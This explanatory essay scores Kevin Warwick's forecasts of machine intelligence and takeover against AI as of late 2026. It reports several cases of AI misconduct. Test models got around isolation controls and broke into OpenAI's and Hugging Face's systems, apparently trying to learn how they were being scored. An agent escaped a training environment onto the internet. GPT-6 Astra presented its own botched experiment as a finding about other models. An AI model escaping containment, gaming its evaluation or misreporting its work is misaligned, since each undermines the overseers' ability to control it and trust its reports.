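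The estimate was also very ambitious for living neurons. Warwick told Richards that the technical limit was about 150,000 cells. The Engineer gives the human brain 100 billion, nearly 700,000 times as many. Reaching that number takes about 19 doublings, so a laboratory would have to double its number of cells every six to nine months to get there in 10 to 15 years. If Warwick meant a computer instead, how ambitious the estimate was depends on how one measures the size of an artificial brain.

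Warwick sometimes blurred the distinction himself. He told Imanol R.H. that his robots would be conscious once they had enough cells, and he seemed ready to tell The Engineer that a large enough cell culture should have the vote. In both remarks he relied heavily on the number of cells, although he had argued elsewhere that intelligence has many dimensions.

### From 2019 to the present

Warwick gave his most direct later assessment of human-level AI in a June 2019 interview with Abram: "I don't think we're there yet." He added that AI was heading in that direction. He said machines already surpassed people in mathematics and memory, and he thought they could be far more creative too. He considered them weaker at handling many different kinds of task, but said it remained to be seen how much that mattered. It matters a good deal for his forecasts, because human-level AI usually means being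 able to handle that range of tasks.

Abram asked where the technology would lead in the next ten years. Warwick described a good future, in which people link their brains to AI, and a bad one, in which they lose control and their lives. He said some call the bad future the singularity, which he defined as the point when people can no longer control the intelligent machines they have built. When Abram suggested that this must be quite a few years away, Warwick said that for him it was "tomorrow as it were", which conveys urgency but doesn't give a usable date. He was speaking four years before 2023 and neither repeated nor withdrew his forecast for that year.

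Warwick does not appear to have made a new dated forecast between 2023 and 2026. In DevStyler's undated interview *What does it mean to be the world’s first cybernetic man*, he repeated his 1990s warnings about military and trading systems that nobody can simply switch off.

His later statements therefore show a change more in how he presented the danger than in what he thought of it. After his implants he spent more time on the attractions of becoming a cyborg, and he came to treat the fate of people who refused as an acceptable consequence. He also became less willing to name a year when machines would take over. Nothing suggests he thought the danger had receded, and in 2019 he still described machines being more intelligent than people as a "very, very dangerous scenario".

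## How do his forecasts compare with AI at the end of 2026?

Some of Warwick's dates have passed, so those forecasts can be scored. Each is a hit if the event happened in time and a miss if it did not. A forecast that gives a range of dates stays open until the event happens or the range ends. Forecasts that something "could" happen can hardly be refuted unless they come with a probability, so for those the table shows only whether the event happened.

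| Forecast | Event | Date | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Independent, 1995 | Computer matches some human thinking abilities | By 2045 | Hit, but an easy one |
| The Independent, 1995 | Machines could begin to take over | By about 2100 | Open |
| Tech Monitor, probably 1995 | Robots could be as intelligent as humans | By 2010 | Did not happen, but "could" |
| Blurb, 1997 | Robots with the brain power of cats | By 2002 | Miss |
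| Description of Warwick's book, 1997 | Robots could be as intelligent as humans | 2007 | Did not happen, but "could" |
| Blurb, 1997 | Robots more intelligent than humans | 2007–2047 | Open |
| Chapter in the 1998 edition | Machines keep people as labourers | 2050 | Open, and only a scenario |
| Salon, 1999 | Computer brains with the power of human brains | 2019–2029 | Hit on calculating speed, open on ability |
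| Smith, interviews from 2000 | Computers eclipse human intelligence | 2020–2030 | Open |
| Olson, 2011 | A machine passes the Turing test | About 2013 | Miss, by one year or by 12 |
| Olson, 2011 | Human-level AI "plausible" | 2023 | Did not happen, on most definitions |
| Olson, 2011 | Humans in a "terrible situation" | About 2043 | Open |

The blurb's range of 2007 to 2047 is still open, but the years that have passed can already count for or against it. The range covers 41 calendar years, and 20 of them will have gone by the end of 2026. Someone who thought every year equally likely would have given a 49% chance that robots more intelligent than humans would exist by then. Their absence is about as surprising as losing a coin toss, so it is very weak evidence against the forecast.

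By the end of 2026, eight of the 11 years in Warwick's 1999 range of 2019 to 2029 have passed, or 73%. If machines have not yet matched humans, that is mild evidence against the forecast. But Warwick never said the years were equally likely, and a forecaster who expected progress to accelerate would give more weight to the later ones.

If "power" in the Salon forecast means calculations per second, machines reached the forecast level before its date range began. Moravec estimated that the whole brain performs ten trillion calculations per second, and single graphics cards passed that figure by about 2017. People used those cards mostly for video games and didn't consider them intelligent.

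### Cats by 2002

The publisher's schedule was based on a generous claim in the description of Warwick's book, that he had already built robots "with the brain power of a wasp". The Reading robots could move around a pen without hitting things, but a wasp also flies, hunts, builds a nest and finds its way home. The robots therefore had further to go than the schedule allowed for.

In 2002 robots were far from matching a cat. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that went on sale that September, navigated largely by bumping into furniture. Two years later the US military's research agency held a roughly 140-mile desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best one covered about seven miles.

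Robots had improved a lot by the next deadlines, but each could do very little. Six driverless vehicles completed a course through a mock town in 2007. In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, could fold towels it had never seen before, but it took about 25 minutes per towel. No robot came close to human intelligence in either year.

Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. The AI models that might guide future robots are also good at judging space from pictures. *FlowBench* (2026) tests this spatial judgement. On questions about how objects in real images relate to one another, such as which is closer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and people scored 87.2%. On questions about set distances, the model scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. People did better than all the base models on simulated scenes. These comparisons are rough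 because the people and the models answered different sets of questions.

AI can answer questions about a photograph, but no single robot does everything a cat does, which includes running, jumping, climbing, hunting and looking after itself in unfamiliar places. Whether any robot has a cat's "brain power" depends on what the phrase means, which the publisher didn't explain. Even if today's best robots count, they came about two decades later than forecast.

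### Has AI reached human level?

The case for human-level AI is much stronger for software than for robots. In 2026 AI systems made progress on some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. One is computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The other is a reported formalization, in the proof-checking language Lean, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers.

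These results count against the objection, borrowed from Penrose, that programs lack mathematical insight. If the machines managed this without insight, then some of the hardest mathematics doesn't require it, and the lack of it would not hold machines back.

The ARC-AGI-3 test measures something closer to everyday cleverness, using small games whose rules and goals players have to work out for themselves. When the test came out in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a score of 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

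The human standard for these scores is fairly demanding. *VISTA* (2026) reports that the organizers recruited 486 members of the public and had ten newcomers try each game. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of moves among players who finished it, so it excludes everyone who gave up or ran out of time. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, said that this earlier model beat the baseline on 96% of levels, which he regarded as effectively human performance.

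Models do worse at ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave them tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, and graded the results as they would an employee's. The two best models met 65% of the criteria. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models. A careful junior researcher would probably have noticed the mistake.

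Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so benchmarks seem to be a poor guide to how well a model does a job. The tasks make models look somewhat worse than they are, because Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task once a model could usually do it acceptably.

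Kelly and colleagues tested reliability instead, writing 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a question counted only if they answered it and its close variants correctly on every try. The researchers had started from questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong, so the best models are probably more reliable than this on everyday questions.

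Gaps like these can close quickly. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, has a human baseline of 83.7%, based on only nine people. The claim on its website that people outperformed every model tested is now crossed out.

Whether Warwick's dates were right depends on what "human-level" means. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that equals most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer, and he judged that Fable 5.2 was "almost" there. His definition excludes physical work, and it excludes most whole jobs because only part of each is done on a computer. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the newsletter Latent Space reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, thought such AI had already arrived.

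In 2023 the best-known model was OpenAI's GPT-4, which wrote fluently on almost any subject but could not do a day's work unsupervised. It was human-level only if conversation and written exams are enough to qualify. By Mollick's definition, the 2023 forecast was about three years too early, a small error for one made 12 years ahead.

The range of 2019 to 2029 looks better. By Mollick's definition, it has nearly come true, with three years left. If human-level AI has to match people across the whole range of intellectual tasks, the forecast has not yet come true but still could, because the best models still fail at some tasks that most adults can do. If a machine also has to match people at physical work, three years looks very short.

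### Do machines control anything?

Warwick thought machines would gain power because people depend on networks they cannot switch off, armies let weapons make decisions, and machines would pursue their own goals.

People have become more dependent on networks, as Warwick expected. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, forcing airlines to cancel flights and hospitals to cancel appointments. But no machine gained power from it, and engineers restored most of the computers within days. Andrew thought this kind of harm was more likely than a takeover.

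Warwick also thought competition would stop owners from switching their machines off. OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is some evidence against this. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, says the company had slowed model development so that it could improve security, including a two-week pause in one kind of training. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the safeguards the company now uses.

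A company facing fierce competition therefore voluntarily stopped some of its work, but it kept running the products its customers use. Warwick's argument was about systems that people already rely on, which are much harder to pause than a model that nobody depends on yet.

Militaries already let machines make some decisions, and did so before Warwick wrote about it. Since about 1980 warships have carried the Phalanx gun, which can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles without a separate order for each one. In Ukraine, some drones can finish an attack on their own after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Both reflect the pressure Warwick described, because waiting for a person to act may take too long. But there is no public sign that any government has let a machine decide whether to start a war, as the defence system does in his 1997 article.

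The best evidence for Warwick's fears is that machines have acted outside their instructions. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes security tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of another company, Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target. In the same year, other developers reported agents entering outside systems during tests.

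Warwick was right, then, that a machine can do harmful things its makers never asked for, but the motive was different from the one he expected. METR, an independent evaluator, found that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test, which is much narrower than self-preservation, let alone ruling people. The case is also a partial answer to Whitby, who doubted that machines would have any reason to dominate us, because it shows that they can cause serious trouble without wanting to dominate anyone.

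People could still stop AI systems, though not always quickly. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) reports on an agent that reached the internet from a training environment in September. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that now halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. Output also stops if the system itself fails. The improvement is smaller than the two figures suggest, because the 35 seconds begin only once someone has decided to act, and noticing the problem may now take longer than stopping it.

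Nothing like machine dominance exists at the end of 2026. People decide which models to train, run and shut down, and they have changed those decisions at short notice. The agents escaped particular controls for a limited time, which is very different from making irreversible decisions for humanity. Still, OpenAI's system covers only its own research computers, so it does not protect against models that other people run.

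### From robots to server farms

In the 1990s, Warwick and his publisher expected human-level machines to come from robots, as their brain power rose from an insect's to a cat's and then a person's. In the 2011 interview with Olson, he guessed instead that human-level AI would be neural network software running on thousands of linked computers in a server farm.

The later guess fits the history of language models much better. Companies train these neural networks in data centres, mostly by having them predict the next piece of a text. The models learned from human writing without needing a body or passing through a stage of cat-like intelligence. GPT-4, for example, could discuss contract law before any robot could reliably tidy a kitchen.

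Moravec noticed in the 1980s that it is easier to get computers to reason like adults than to perceive and move like small children. That is a problem for any forecast in which machines match animals before they match people, including his own. The pattern still appears in Kelly and colleagues' results, where 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

Warwick deserves some credit for the 2011 guess. He made it a year before a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and persuaded many researchers to take the approach seriously. The guess also changes his argument about control. Software on a server farm needs buildings and electricity that its owner can cut off, but unlike a wheeled robot in a pen, it can be copied and can reach other computers over the internet.

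### The dates still ahead

Current forecasts disagree about whether machines will surpass people within Warwick's ranges. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, Warwick's forecasts for 2019 to 2030 will be correct even on a strict definition of intellectual work.

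The Forecasting Research Institute published much later dates in June 2026. Its panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) said 2047, the last year of the range in Warwick's blurb.

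Different definitions don't fully explain the gap of about 20 years. Beating top experts is harder than beating professionals at the 90th percentile, yet Lifland and colleagues expect it much sooner. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the institute polled its panel in April and May, before most of the year's best-known results in mathematics. Lifland and colleagues relied heavily on a recent estimate by METR that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

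Their own forecasts have also changed a lot. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up from AI by November was below 4% under even their most aggressive model. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster had already moved his median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. Forecasts that change this quickly are an unreliable standard for judging Warwick's, and new evidence could push them later again.

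Both forecasts are about what machines will be able to do, and neither gives a date for machines taking control. Lifland and colleagues warn that we would be in an "extremely bad position" if we built better AI using a misaligned AI researcher, an AI system whose goals differ from those its makers intended. That sounds like the "terrible situation" Warwick expected around 2043, but it would arise only if companies failed to solve misalignment first. Machines could therefore reach all these milestones early without making his takeover dates more accurate.
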